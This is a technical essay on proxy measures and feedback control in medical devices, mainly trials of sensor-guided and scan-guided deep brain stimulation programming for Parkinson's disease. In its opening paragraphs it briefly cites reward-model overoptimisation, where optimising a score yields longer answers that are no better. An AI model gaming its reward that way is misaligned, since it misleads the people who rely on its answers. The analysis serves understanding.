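Here a is the treatment's effect on the signal, b is the change in the outcome per unit change in the signal, and c is the treatment's effect on the outcome by every other route. Suppose a treatment improves the signal by 10 points (a = 10) and each point brings 0.3 points of benefit (b = 0.3), for a benefit of 3 points. If side effects do 4 points of harm (c = −4), the patient ends up 1 point worse off. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a measure associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome worse.

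When a sensor reading reflects only a symptom of the underlying problem, improving the reading may have no effect on the outcome. A sedative might reduce the tremor reading from a wrist sensor, because Parkinson's tremor usually stops during sleep, but drowsiness would not treat the disease and could increase the risk of a fall. In AI, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a score that rises with answer length because informative answers tend to be longer, so optimising the score produces longer answers that are no better.

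A proxy that works for one treatment may therefore fail for another. For example, less tremor after a change in stimulation may mean something different from less tremor after a sedative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that designers need to validate a proxy under the interventions it will guide, but cautions that these mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful.

### How sensor error reaches the patient

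In continuous control, even a proxy that is a good guide to the outcome can cause harm if the sensor misreads it. The effect follows from the equations of a basic feedback loop. Take an insulin pump after its glucose level has settled:

u = C(r − (y + n))

y = Bu + d

The symbols have these meanings:

- y is the true glucose level, and n is the sensor's error, so the reading is y + n.
- r is the set point.
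- u is the rate of insulin delivery.
- C is the strength of the controller's response to a gap between the set point and the reading.
- B is the body's response to insulin.
- d is the glucose level that the patient would have without insulin from the pump.

Insulin lowers glucose, so B is negative. C is also negative, because a reading above the set point must increase the dose. Their product, L = BC, is therefore positive. Substituting the expression for u into the equation for y gives:

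y = L(r − n − y) + d

Collecting the terms in y and dividing by 1 + L gives:

y = T(r − n) + S d, where T = L / (1 + L) and S = 1 / (1 + L)

T is the fraction of the set point, and of any sensor error, that reaches the patient's true glucose. S is the fraction of a disturbance, such as a meal or illness, that remains. T and S always add up to 1, so a controller that responds more strongly to disturbances also passes on more of the sensor's error.

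With L = 9, for example, T is 0.9 and S is 0.1. If the set point is 110 mg/dL and glucose would otherwise be 250, the true level with an accurate sensor is 0.9 × 110 + 0.1 × 250 = 124. If the sensor reads 20 mg/dL too low, then n is −20 and the true level becomes 142, so 18 mg/dL of the 20 mg/dL sensor error is added to the patient's actual glucose.

Many controllers also use integral action, adding up the remaining gap over time and changing the dose until the gap disappears. At steady state this makes T equal to 1 and S equal to 0, so the disturbance no longer affects the patient's glucose, but the full sensor error does. If the sensor reads 20 units too low, the controller holds true glucose at 130 while the display shows 110. A sensor that reads 40 units too high is more dangerous, because the controller holds true glucose at 70, the usual threshold for a low.

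The equations leave out the fact that a real pump cannot take insulin back, so it can correct low glucose only by giving less. T and S also vary with how fast the signal changes. Designers can make T small for rapid fluctuations, so the controller filters out most sensor jitter. It cannot filter out a steady error in the same way, because a sensor that reads 20 too low produces the same signal as a real fall of 20 in glucose. A separate measurement, such as a finger-prick test, can reveal the difference.

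Random sensor error harms a parameter search more than steady bias does, while the reverse is true of continuous control. If a sensor adds the same amount to every setting's score, the search still picks the same setting, but random errors between tests can change the ranking. A sensor with a steady bias but little noise could therefore be adequate for choosing a stimulator setting but unsafe for continuous control.

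### Why a steady reading can hide deterioration

A well-controlled signal also becomes less informative about the patient. The economist Milton Friedman explained the general point with a thermostat. In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns more fuel on cold days and the indoor temperature hardly changes. Someone who knew nothing about furnaces might find no correlation between fuel use and indoor temperature and conclude that the furnace does not heat the house.

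*When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) simulates a controller that uses integral action to hold a signal steady against a randomly varying disturbance. The controller's output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance. The disturbance could affect the controller only through the signal, yet the signal's correlations with the disturbance (0.043) and the output (0.002) were too small to distinguish from zero in those runs.

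A closed-loop device can keep a sensor reading stable while the patient gets worse. Suppose a person with an insulin pump develops an infection that makes their body less sensitive to insulin. The pump might increase the daily dose from 40 units to 60 and keep average glucose near its usual level. Similarly, a ventilator that adjusts oxygen automatically might keep a patient's blood oxygen reading at 94% by raising the oxygen in the supplied air from 30% to 60%. Both patients now need much more treatment to maintain the same reading.

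If the patient keeps getting worse, the device eventually reaches its maximum dose and the reading begins to drift. An alarm based only on the reading would not sound until then. An alarm for a rising dose could sound much earlier, although it would need to allow for ordinary causes such as a large meal.

No medical loop holds its signal perfectly steady. Insulin takes time to work, so glucose still rises after meals, and the size of those rises gives some information about the patient. This loss of information also occurs only under continuous control. After a parameter search ends, the stimulator does not compensate if the patient's movement worsens, so a later sensor test can still detect the change.

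Steady control also complicates research. If every patient in a study has a pump that holds average glucose close to 110, glucose will vary too little between them to predict much about their health. A weak correlation in that group could mean that the pumps are working, just as the steady temperature in Friedman's house means that the furnace is working, so it would not show that glucose is unimportant. Goodhart's regularity has collapsed here too, but without harming the patients.

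## What happened when wearable sensors chose brain stimulator settings?

Wenzel and colleagues studied 23 people with Parkinson's disease, comparing each patient's existing standard-of-care stimulator settings with settings an algorithm chose from the readings of a finger-worn sensor. The two did about equally well on the sensor's measurements, but the standard-of-care settings did better when a clinician examined the patients.

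The CLOVER-DBS trial took place at two German centres, with 20 patients in Berlin and three in Hamburg. All had received electrodes in the STN on both sides at least six months earlier. Twenty had directional leads, and three had leads with eight plain rings. To take part, patients needed standard-of-care settings that had not changed for four weeks and lowered their UPDRS-III score by at least 30%. The researchers excluded people whose main symptom was tremor because they considered tremor a less reliable signal than slowness and stiffness.

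CLOVER-DBS had no primary endpoint, the outcome researchers normally name in advance as the main test of a treatment. Kühn, Wenzel and colleagues (2018) had already announced, in an abstract also titled *CLOVER-DBS*, that the study would not test a statistical hypothesis. The researchers also compared the two methods on several measures without correcting for the number of comparisons, so at least one difference was more likely to look significant by chance.

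### One cycle of the search

Patients arrived off their medication. The team switched the stimulator off for at least 30 minutes, then recorded a UPDRS-III score and a full set of sensor tasks on both sides of the body. The search worked on one side of the brain at a time and repeated the same cycle:

1. The software proposes a pattern of contacts and a current.
2. The clinician programs them and looks for side effects. If the proposed current causes any, the clinician uses the highest current that does not.
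3. The team waits at least 30 seconds for the stimulation to take effect.
4. The patient performs one movement task with the opposite hand, since each half of the brain mainly controls the other side of the body. The sensor's software scores the movement.
5. The software adds the score to its map of results and proposes the next setting.

The search was much like the routine of Gülke and colleagues, looking first for the best height along the lead and then the best direction, with the same stopping rule. It also varied the current at both stages. Each search began with three to six preset settings. Searching took an average of 17.9 cycles per side (range 7 to 30) and 1.9 hours in all. Ordinary programming had taken about 4.1 hours, but the researchers estimated that figure afterwards from charts and patients' histories, so the time saved is uncertain.

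The software used one measurement throughout its search for settings, either the speed or the size of the movement. The researchers chose between the two based on earlier patients' results and, where they could, on how much each one had changed when the patient's stimulator was on. The clinician rated stiffness in every cycle, but the software did not use that rating. It also had no information about walking, speech or the combined effect of stimulating both sides.

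Afterwards the team tested the algorithm's settings and the standard-of-care settings in random order, giving each 30 minutes to take effect. Neither the patient nor the examining physician knew which settings were running.

### Equal on the sensor, worse on the examination

Both sets of settings helped a great deal compared with no stimulation. These are the median results, with lower scores better on both measures:

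| Measure | Standard-of-care settings | Algorithm's settings | p-value for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UPDRS-III score | 21 | 25 | 0.02 |
| Improvement in UPDRS-III | 49% | 37% | |
| Sensor score | 1.28 | 1.20 | 0.42 |
| Improvement in sensor score | 30% | 38% | |

The UPDRS-III comparison covers 19 of the 23 patients. One patient stopped because of fatigue. The researchers excluded two others because one side had been programmed wrongly, and a third because side effects from the algorithm's settings forced a change during the blinded test.

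The 4-point gap on the UPDRS-III is slightly below the usual 5-point threshold, although Wenzel and colleagues say it may just reach clinical relevance. When they scored each side of the body separately, which let them use 41 sides, standard care again did better (p = 0.02). The median improvement on the right side was 47% with standard care and 33% with sensor-chosen settings. On the left side, it was 63% and 45%. This analysis uses the same examinations, so it adds little independent evidence.

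The algorithm's lead on the sensor, 38% against 30%, could easily have arisen by chance in so small a group, so it doesn't show that the algorithm beat standard care on that measure. The trial does suggest that a sensor can miss a difference that a clinician detects. Standard care was ahead by 0.52 standard deviations on the UPDRS-III, while the algorithm was ahead by 0.21 on the sensor. However, the researchers did not test whether those two gaps differ from each other, and a significant result on one measure with a non-significant result on another does not by itself prove that the measures disagree.

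Other observations agreed with the UPDRS-III. In most patients, the differences that the blinded physician saw but could not score, such as in how the patient walked, favoured the standard-of-care settings. After the blinded tests, each patient and physician agreed on which settings to keep. Only three patients went home with the algorithm's settings, and one of them reported a lasting benefit. Some patients may have preferred the stimulation they were used to, but the choice also reflects things that neither measure covers.

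The outcome measure can determine which method appears better. Wenzel and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Pulliam and colleagues (2015) used the same kind of motion sensor both to choose settings and to judge them. The algorithm outperformed a clinician's contact-by-contact survey, but most of the advantage came from higher voltages, and the researchers neither compared UPDRS-III scores nor carried out a blinded examination. If CLOVER-DBS had measured only the sensor score, its algorithm would have looked at least as good as standard care.

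### Where the two methods put the current

The researchers used scans to locate every lead on a standard brain map. The clinicians' and the algorithm's on-or-off settings matched for 54% of contacts. Of the contacts that clinicians had switched on, 89% lay inside the STN or at its border, compared with 70% of those the algorithm switched on.

The algorithm tended to choose contacts higher up the lead. Its active contacts were on average 0.8 mm higher than the clinicians', 0.4 mm further forward and 0.2 mm further to the side (p < 0.001). The total shift was about 0.9 mm, a little over half the length of one contact. The algorithm's choices also varied more between patients, with a mean distance between active contacts of 3.9 mm, compared with 3.1 mm for standard care.

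The published account is inconsistent about how far the algorithm's contacts were from the anatomical target. According to the abstract, they were farther away than those chosen by standard care. In the results section, the mean distances were 2.0 mm for the algorithm and 1.8 mm for standard care, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The difference was also not significant among patients who had the latest version of the algorithm (2.2 mm versus 1.8 mm, p = 0.14).

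The abstract may reflect a separate comparison with chance. The researchers shuffled the active contacts 10,000 times, and the shuffled contacts lay 2.3 mm from the target on average. Standard-of-care contacts were clearly closer than that (p < 0.001), while the evidence that the algorithm's contacts were closer was weaker (p = 0.07). This difference in evidence doesn't show that the algorithm's contacts were farther from the target than the standard-of-care contacts, and the direct comparison leaves that question open.

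A significant upward shift can occur even when distances from the target are similar, because a contact 1 mm above the target is as far from it as one 1 mm below.

The clinicians may also have had an advantage on this measure, because the Berlin centre routinely located its patients' leads on scans and occasionally used the images to help with programming. In those cases, the standard-of-care contacts were near the target partly because the clinicians had aimed for it. Distance from the target explained only about 9% of the variation in benefit, so an average difference of 0.2 mm could not account for much of the gap on the UPDRS-III, even if the target is in the right place.

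### Why did the algorithm's settings do worse?

The sensor measured one aspect of one movement, so the algorithm may have improved that aspect to the detriment of everything else. Wenzel and colleagues favour this explanation. They note that the algorithm optimised the sensor measure efficiently, but patients and the blinded physician noticed advantages of standard care.

The results give some support to the narrow proxy explanation. A poor search, a noisy sensor or too little current should all produce settings that are worse on both measures, including the sensor score. A narrow proxy should produce a split between the measures, which is roughly what happened. The support is limited because the split itself is uncertain with only 19 patients, and because several of the other problems were clearly present.

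#### Noise in short tests

The algorithm scored each setting on a single sensor task after a wait of about 30 seconds. Keeping the best of about 18 such scores favours settings that scored well by chance, as the 18-setting example showed. The algorithm worked better in patients whose best and worst sensor scores during the search were further apart, and in those who responded well to both levodopa and their standard-of-care settings. The researchers conclude that the method needs a quick, strong response to tell one setting from another.

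However, when the team retested the chosen settings after a 30-minute wait and on a fuller set of tasks, the sensor score was still 38% better than without stimulation. Noise alone does not explain this very well, because an advantage due to luck should have disappeared on retesting.

One patient also developed involuntary movements on the algorithm's settings, but only after a delay. The 30-second tests were too short to detect this side effect, even if they had been repeated.

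#### An unfinished algorithm

The researchers tried six versions of the algorithm during the trial, adjusting its weighting by hand based on earlier patients' results. Poor early versions could therefore have made the average result worse. In the abstract, the researchers emphasise that patients who had the latest version showed no significant difference in UPDRS-III scores.

That comparison included only eight patients. Their median improvement was 47% with standard care and 33% with the algorithm, a slightly wider gap than in the whole group. The gap in absolute scores was narrower, at 23 against 25. In standard deviations it was 0.39, compared with 0.52 for the whole group. A difference of that size would usually go undetected in a trial of eight people. When the researchers scored the two sides of the body separately in this subgroup, the advantage of standard care was of borderline significance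 (p = 0.05) and about as large as in the whole group. The latest version of the algorithm may have been better than earlier ones, but the data do not show that it matched standard care.

The algorithm was also limited to settings at 130 pulses per second. Clinicians had chosen a different rate for 6 of the 22 patients who finished, so the search could not have reached the standard-of-care setting for those six.

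#### Too little current

Average current was 2.6 mA with the algorithm and 3.0 mA with standard care. This difference was not significant, but the lower a patient's current was with the algorithm relative to standard care, the less that patient tended to benefit from the algorithm. If benefit is expressed as a fraction in the researchers' statistical model, as the numbers suggest, each milliampere of difference corresponded to about 7 percentage points of improvement. The average difference of 0.4 mA would then account for about 3 of the 12 percentage points between the two methods.

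Wenzel and colleagues suggest that contacts outside the best region might cause side effects at lower currents and so prevent clinicians from raising the current far enough. A more mundane explanation is that the algorithm's search may often have ended on one of its preset starting points. In the list of final settings, the algorithm's settings used exactly 1 or 2 mA on 20 of 44 sides, compared with 1 of 44 for standard care. The researchers do not say which settings were the starting points.

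#### A strong comparator

Clinicians had treated these patients for an average of about a year after surgery. They had seen them walk and talk, heard how they managed at home and adjusted the stimulation over several visits, whereas the algorithm used only finger movements recorded in one morning. All the patients had also qualified for the trial partly because their existing settings had worked well on the UPDRS-III, which left little room for improvement on that measure.

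The entry rule could also explain why the sensor and clinical results differed, so it deserves as much attention as the narrow proxy. It selected people whose standard-of-care settings performed well on the clinical examination, but no similar rule applied to the sensor. The algorithm might compare better with standard care in people who have just had surgery or whose present settings work badly.

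#### The manufacturer's role

Boston Scientific, which makes the stimulators used in the trial, paid for the research, and three of the ten authors were its employees. The company helped to design the study, drafted the methods section and reviewed the statistics, while two university researchers did the analysis independently. A commercial interest would probably favour the new algorithm, so it is unlikely to explain the finding that standard care did better. It matters more when judging favourable results from the same programme.

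### Related trials in Tokyo and Hamburg

A team in Tokyo had tested the approach in 12 patients whose leads had eight plain rings, which leave fewer settings to search. *Closed Loop Programming Evaluation Using External Responses for Deep Brain Stimulation (CLOVER-DBS)* (Sasaki, Oyama and colleagues, 2018) compared the algorithm with expert programming. The algorithm needed 22.5 steps on average and the expert 53.8. A blinded neurologist then scored each patient on both settings, in random order. The mean UPDRS-III score fell from 38.6 to 20.2 with the algorithm and to 17.4 with the expert, and the difference in improvement was not significant.

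Members of the Tokyo group later summarised the completed trial in Wong, Deuschl and colleagues (2022), *Proceedings of the Ninth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, emphasising the reduction in steps and how little work was left for the clinician. According to Wenzel and colleagues, the Tokyo expert programmed the standard-of-care settings on the day of the study visit, so had no months of follow-up to draw on. This makes the comparison fairer to the algorithm than the German one. The saving in steps is also more credible than the German saving in hours, because the researchers counted the steps directly for both methods.

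The second trial, in Hamburg, changed the score that guides the search. Gülke and colleagues thought that a single measure of slowness might have failed to represent the patient's overall condition in the earlier studies. Their version combined up to four symptoms on each side of the body. It gave most weight to symptoms that were severe without treatment and improved a lot with stimulation. A symptom that fell from 4 to 0 got a weight of 1, one that fell from 2 to 0 got 0.5, and one that fell from 2 to 1 got 0.125. The exact method is proprietary, but these examples fit a simple formula:

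weight = (improvement)² / (4 × untreated score)

Squaring the improvement makes the search focus on symptoms that respond well. A symptom that does not respond gets no weight, however much it troubles the patient.

In ten patients, median UPDRS-III scores improved by 69.8% with the new algorithm and 66.2% with standard care. The median difference was 2 points in the algorithm's favour and was not significant (p = 0.172). *Closed-loop algorithm guided programming with multiple inputs*, an abstract from the same hospital, reports improvements of 63.2% and 55.3%, again without a significant difference. Its patients probably overlap with those ten, so it should not count as a separate trial.

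This table compares improvement over no stimulation in the three trials. The Tokyo percentages come from the mean scores, and the others are medians.

| Trial | What guided the search | UPDRS-III: standard care | UPDRS-III: algorithm | Sensor: standard care | Sensor: algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berlin and Hamburg | One sensor measure | 49% | 37% | 30% | 38% |
| Tokyo | Sensor score | 55% | 48% | 35% | 33% |
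| Hamburg | Sensor and clinician scores | 66% | 70% | 31% | 44% |

In all three trials, the algorithm did better relative to standard care on the sensor than on the UPDRS-III. We would expect this if the algorithm's search improved the sensor reading more than the patient's overall movement. But the difference in Tokyo was tiny, and the Hamburg sensor figures cover only slowness. For tremor at rest, the sensor showed a median improvement of 99% with standard care and 61% with the algorithm. All three trials also used the same algorithm, and the German trials shared several researchers and a trial registration, so the results are not independent.

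In Hamburg, Gülke and colleagues found more direct evidence that the choice of score matters. They compared the setting that had the best combined score with the settings that scored best for each single symptom. The settings differed on 19 of 20 sides, usually in both the current and the choice of contacts. A search guided by tapping alone would therefore often have chosen a different setting. Some of these differences may be noise, because chance can affect which of two nearly equal settings scores higher.

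The Hamburg algorithm did better than its predecessor, but its broader score may not be the reason, because other things had changed too. Median current was 3.3 mA for both methods, so the shortfall in the earlier trial had disappeared. The patients also responded better to stimulation, improving by 66% on standard-of-care settings compared with 49% in the earlier trial. To isolate the effect of the score, researchers would have to run the old and new searches in the same patients and compare the results on an independent measure.

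The broader score also relied less on the sensor. For a typical side, it combined three symptoms, two rated by the clinician and one by the sensor, and it always included arm stiffness. The combined score correlated at 0.95 with the total UPDRS-III score, as expected when the two share several ratings. Its correlation of 0.81 with the items for posture, walking and other functions of the trunk is more useful because the combined score did not include those items, but that correlation comes from only ten patients.

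The weights, which determined what the algorithm optimised, depended on how each symptom had responded to the patient's standard-of-care settings. Someone who has just had surgery has no such responses to use, so clinicians would need another way to set the weights. Automated programming would save the most time for these patients.

Two of the six authors were Boston Scientific employees, as were some authors in the earlier trial. The researchers followed nobody beyond the one-day visit. They point out that the patients already did so well on standard care that the algorithm had little room to show an advantage. Finding no difference in ten people is weak evidence that the two methods are equivalent, so a larger trial would be needed to establish that.

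### Tuning stimulation to walking

Sensors can also measure walking, which is closer to daily life than finger tapping. Clinicians usually program stimulators while the patient is sitting, and settings that help the hands do not always help walking. Fekri Azgomi, Louie and colleagues (2025) used body-worn sensors to search for settings that improved walking in three patients in San Francisco, as reported in *Modeling and optimizing deep brain stimulation to enhance gait in Parkinson’s disease*. The electrodes were in the globus pallidus, another common target for DBS, and the patients took their usual medication.

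The researchers combined four measurements into a Walking Performance Index:

WPI = [V + A + (1 − L) + (1 − T)] / 4

V is walking speed and A is the size of the arm swing. L and T are the variability of step length and step time. The formula subtracts both because uneven steps often go with instability and falls. The researchers first put each measurement on a common scale, then expressed the final index relative to the patient's result on the clinical setting at the same visit.

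For each setting, patients walked 200 steps around a 6-metre loop, not counting turns, with at least 15 minutes between settings. The team used Gaussian process regression, the statistical model usually used in Bayesian optimisation, to estimate the index for untested combinations of current, pulse rate and pulse length, while keeping the contacts fixed. After about 11 settings, they used the model to predict the best and worst settings, tested both at the next visit alongside the clinical setting, and updated the model. The team found their preferred settings after 13, 20 and 11 tests.

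This is much slower than a finger-tapping search. Visits were 64 days apart on average, while CLOVER-DBS tested about 18 settings per side in a single session. Longer tests provide more information about each setting but leave time for fewer settings.

The index rose in all three patients, but its components did not all improve:

| Change from clinical setting | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 |
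| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking Performance Index | +18% | +2% | +8% |
| Walking speed | +21% | +2% | +0.4% |
| Arm swing | +3% | +2% | +5% |
| Variability of step time | −47% | −35% | −11% |
| Variability of step length | +19% | −20% | +22% |

Step length became more variable in patients 1 and 3 while the index improved. The index weights its components equally, so a gain in speed or step timing can offset a loss elsewhere. The value of this trade-off depends on how each component affects the risk of falling, but the study did not measure falls. Fekri Azgomi and colleagues suggest that future versions could weight the components by their effect on function or quality of life.

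In Patient 2, all four components improved, two of them by a large percentage, yet the index rose by only 2%, which shows how much the scaling matters. Patient 3's index rose by 8% even though step lengths became less regular. A different way of putting the measurements on a common scale could have changed the ranking of these results, and perhaps of the settings themselves. Each gain also comes from the best of 11 to 20 settings, so some of it may be luck, which matters most for the 2% gain.

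The researchers checked the index by comparing settings within the same patient, which is the comparison needed when searching for a patient's best setting. This gives the index an advantage over most of the wearable scores tested in Parkinson's disease. After each walk, patients who did not know the setting answered questions about effort, balance, symmetry and how the setting felt overall. Settings with a higher index tended to rank higher with the patients, with a slope of 0.58 between the two rankings (p = 0.005). A physiotherapist who did not know the settings also tended to agree with the index.

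If the two sets of rankings have a similar spread, that slope corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58. By the rule for noisy searches, the patient's own opinion would then improve by about a third of any apparent gain in the index. The true share may be higher, because patients' impressions vary from one walk to the next, but it could be much lower, because there were only three patients.

A setting tuned for walking could make other symptoms worse. The search lowered the stimulation rate to 60 pulses per second, from 150 in patient 1 and 130 in patient 2, although clinicians usually rely on high rates to control tremor, stiffness and slowness. The researchers therefore had each patient spend at least an hour on the new setting during ordinary activities and then repeated the UPDRS-III motor examination. They report no significant adverse effect, but examining three people once each could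 easily miss a moderate effect.

Patient 1's neurologist added the walking setting to the stimulator as a second program. The patient could select it for longer walks, then return to the clinical setting for other symptoms. Over the next 64 days, the patient used the walking program for an average of 4 hours and 37 minutes a day. The patient knew which program was running, so expectation may have influenced the choice. Still, a setting chosen for one activity does less harm during other activities if the patient can switch it off afterward.

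## Is the anatomical target a better guide than the sensor?

A program that chose stimulator settings from brain scans nearly matched standard care on the clinical examination, but most patients preferred their standard-care settings. In other studies, settings that looked right on a scan worked poorly. Researchers estimate the anatomical target from earlier patients' scores, so errors in those scores or in the scans can make the target wrong.

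### How researchers estimate a target

Researchers first locate each patient's lead by aligning an MRI scan taken before surgery, which shows the brain structures, with a CT scan taken afterward, which shows the metal lead. Software then traces the lead and uses the distortion around the metal to work out which way its segments face. The brain can shift during surgery, so the software must correct for the mismatch between the scans. An error in the lead's rotation would make the model steer current in the wrong direction.

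The next step is to model which tissue the current activates. Software calculates the electric field around the active contacts and usually counts tissue as activated where the field exceeds 0.2 volts per millimetre. *Stimulation maps* explains that this cut-off represents nerve fibres 3 to 4 micrometres thick and ignores their direction. Real fibres vary in thickness, and their direction affects how easily they respond. The model also treats activation as all or nothing, even for fibres close to the boundary.

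To combine patients, researchers warp each brain to fit a standard template, which gives the same structure roughly the same coordinates in everyone. The fit is imperfect, and the structures are only millimetres across. In *A Retrospective Comparison of Multiple Approaches to Anatomically Informed Contact Selection*, Brandt, Stopic and colleagues (2024) chose contacts so that the modelled region stopped at the upper border of each patient's own STN. Yet in the template, about 30% of the area these regions shared lay outside the STN.

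Finally, researchers divide the standard brain into tiny cubes called voxels. For each voxel, they collect the scores of all the settings that activated it and compare them with a reference, such as the scores of settings that missed it. If movement improved by 60% on average when stimulation reached a voxel and by 40% when it did not, that voxel scores well. A cluster of high-scoring voxels is called a sweet spot.

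This step has several weaknesses. Each setting activates many voxels, so a voxel with no effect can score well because it is next to one that has an effect. Testing thousands of voxels also produces some good scores by chance, and *How Sample Size Impacts Probabilistic Stimulation Maps in Deep Brain Stimulation* notes that some results disappear after correction for this. Researchers usually discard voxels that few settings reached, so the sweet spot is only the best of the places where surgeons have already put leads.

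The number of patients and the statistical method also affect the result. In *Towards robust probabilistic maps in Deep Brain Stimulation*, Bucciarelli, Vogel and colleagues (2026) recalculated the sweet spot for stiffness as they added patients from a group of 36. With their most reliable method, the overlap between successive sweet spots levelled off at 14 patients with ten test settings each, but at 26 patients with four each. With another method and four settings per patient, the overlap stayed below 10%.

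These figures may be optimistic, because each group contained all the patients from the previous one. A stable sweet spot can also be in the wrong place. If the template fitted every patient's brain badly in the same way, adding patients would not correct the error.

### StimFit: choosing settings from scans

The program StimFit uses the position of the lead to predict how well a setting will work. Its developers trained it on more than 600 settings from 50 patients. It uses the strength and direction of the electric field instead of an all-or-nothing boundary, and makes separate predictions for slowness and stiffness, for tremor and for side effects. For each new lead, it simulates 200 simple settings, takes the most promising one and adjusts the current at each contact in small steps until the predicted benefit stops improving.

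Roediger, Dembek and colleagues (2022), in *Automated deep brain stimulation programming based on electrode location*, compared StimFit with standard care in 35 people with Parkinson's disease at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Patients were off medication and tried both settings in random order, with about 45 minutes for each to take effect. Neither the patients nor the examiner knew which setting was running.

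| Measure | Standard-of-care settings | StimFit settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MDS-UPDRS-III score (lower is better) | 24.7 | 26.3 |
| Overall improvement | 48% | 43% |
| Improvement in slowness and stiffness | 46% | 43% |
| Improvement in tremor | 70% | 62% |
| Patient satisfaction, 0 to 100 | 74 | 55 |

The researchers tested whether StimFit was non-inferior, meaning no more than 5 points worse on the MDS-UPDRS-III. It was 1.6 points worse on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 points worse to 0.9 points better. The whole interval is within the margin, so StimFit was non-inferior. This was a good result because the program needed a few hours of computing, while the patients had spent an average of 28 days in hospitals and clinics for stimulator-related treatment.

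This does not show that scans are a better guide than a sensor. The interval includes a deficit of 4 points, which was the difference between the median scores in CLOVER-DBS. The two trials also enrolled different patients and used different versions of the motor examination.

#### Side effects at first programming

Six patients (17%) had side effects as soon as the team programmed the StimFit settings. Two had muscle contractions, two had slurred speech and two had vertigo. The team lowered the current until the side effects stopped, by 0.41 mA on average, before starting the blinded comparison. The trial therefore tested StimFit's settings after a clinical check, and using them without one would have been less safe.

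Some side effects were expected, because the researchers had allowed StimFit to choose settings with a predicted risk of up to 20%. However, its initial currents were all between 2.3 and 2.5 mA, while standard-of-care currents varied much more. Roediger and colleagues think that StimFit's side-effect predictions depended mainly on the current and only slightly on the lead's position. If so, those predictions made little use of the anatomy.

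#### Why patients preferred standard care

Only 8 of 34 patients gave StimFit the higher satisfaction rating, and three rated the two settings equally. Tremor may explain much of this. StimFit can account for tremor, but the researchers set it to optimise only slowness and stiffness, to test a method that used no information about each patient's symptoms. When they adjusted the ratings for tremor after the trial, the difference between the settings disappeared. This supports the idea that StimFit had the wrong objective for some patients, although the researchers had not planned the analysis.

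StimFit also concentrated stimulation in the dorsolateral (upper, outer) part of the STN, where many researchers place the sweet spot, while stimulation under the clinicians' standard-of-care settings was more scattered in and around that area. Someone who judged the settings by location alone would probably have chosen StimFit's.

### Which image-based strategy?

"Programming from images" can mean several different things. Brandt and colleagues studied 28 patients in Cologne whose clinicians had chosen settings without detailed knowledge of each patient's anatomy. Afterwards, the researchers worked out which contacts five methods would have chosen:

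- a monopolar review, the usual clinical survey of contacts
- a visual strategy that aligned the top of the stimulated region with the top of the STN
- a visual strategy that placed 10 to 25% of the region above the STN
- an algorithm that covered as much as possible of the STN's movement-related part
- an algorithm that covered as much as possible of a published sweet spot

They then measured how much each method's choice overlapped with the stimulation the patient was actually receiving. If a method picks good contacts, patients whose stimulation was closer to its choice should have improved more after a year.

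Only the first visual strategy showed this pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The correlation for monopolar review was 0.19 and not significant. With 54 sides of the brain analyzed, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.10 to 0.57 for the visual strategy and −0.08 to 0.44 for monopolar review. These overlap so much that the study does not show the visual strategy to be better.

The current may also have affected the result. The researchers modelled every method's choice at 2 mA but the patients' stimulation at its actual current. A patient receiving 4 mA would therefore match a method poorly even if the method chose the same contact. If patients with badly placed leads needed more current, they could have had both a poor match and a poor outcome, whatever contact the clinician chose.

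Brandt and colleagues suggest that the sweet-spot algorithm failed because transferring the target from the standard brain to a patient's brain introduced errors. That is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation, because the second visual strategy used the patient's own scan and showed no significant correlation either. The researchers think that strategy may have placed too much of the stimulation outside the STN.

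An expert and a novice using the visual strategies chose almost the same regions, with a median overlap of 0.90 out of 1, and took about two minutes per patient. But nobody in the study tried the settings the strategies suggested, so it is unclear whether switching to them would help.

### Settings that looked right on the scan

In *Validation of automated image-guided programming in STN-DBS for Parkinson's disease* (2026), Umemura, Mizuno and colleagues switched 13 patients to settings chosen from scans using Illumina 3D, a program in which the user marks a target region and regions to avoid. The patients were already doing well on settings that experts had adjusted by hand using images. The researchers kept the current, pulse length and pulse rate the same, so only the shape and position of the stimulated region were meant to change.

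In the first test, the target was the whole STN and the region to avoid was the internal capsule, the nerve bundle beside it. Four patients soon got clearly worse and returned to their old settings. One of them became rigid and unable to move, and his UPDRS-III score rose from 20 to 42. The other nine went home with a controller that let them switch between the old and new settings. Eight chose the old settings within a week, and one kept the new ones because of improved speech.

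At least two months later, the researchers repeated the test with different regions to avoid, hoping to push stimulation towards the dorsolateral STN. Three patients quickly developed tremor, and the other ten went back to their old settings within two weeks.

The motor examination was less clear. An hour after the switch, the average UPDRS-III score was about 3 points worse in each test, but neither change was statistically significant. Umemura and colleagues conclude that an hour may be too short to detect problems that patients notice at home. Patients knew they had switched and may have preferred what they were used to, but that would not easily explain a 22-point rise in one patient's score.

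The study does not show that anatomy is a poor guide, since both sets of settings came from scans. The program optimised its stated target, but that target was too crude because it gave every part of the STN equal value, whereas the experts had aimed for the dorsolateral part. Programming it to avoid the internal capsule may have made matters worse, because the capsule lies on the outer side of the STN, near the part where stimulation works best.

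The program also spread positive and negative current across nearly all the contacts, which may have made the stimulated region too small. A clinician could have raised the current in response, but the study design did not allow this. The researchers also relied on the commercial software's estimate of each lead's position and rotation without checking it independently, so a shift that looked small on screen could have been larger in the brain.

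### Distance compared with a full map

Distance from the target does not account for the direction of a miss or how far the current spreads. In *Probabilistic mapping of the antiparkinsonian effects of pallidal deep brain stimulation*, the full map explained 72% of the variation in improvement, compared with 22% for distance. The map included "sour spots" where stimulation was associated with worse movement. A contact 3 mm from the target might therefore be in helpful tissue if it is on one side and harmful tissue if it is on the other.

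The 72% figure exaggerates the map's advantage. To get it, the researchers sorted the voxels in each patient's stimulated region into 15 groups by map score and used the count in each group to predict that patient's improvement. With 15 predictors and 39 patients, even predictors unrelated to improvement would explain 39% of the variation on average (15/38) by fitting noise. With nine predictors, the figure fell from 72% to 57%.

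A better test is to predict the outcome for a patient the model has not seen. When the researchers left out one patient at a time, the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.62, or about 38% of the variation. With a map made using different software and statistics, the correlation was only 0.38, or about 14% of the variation. The two maps had similar broad gradients, but their spatial correlation was just 0.26.

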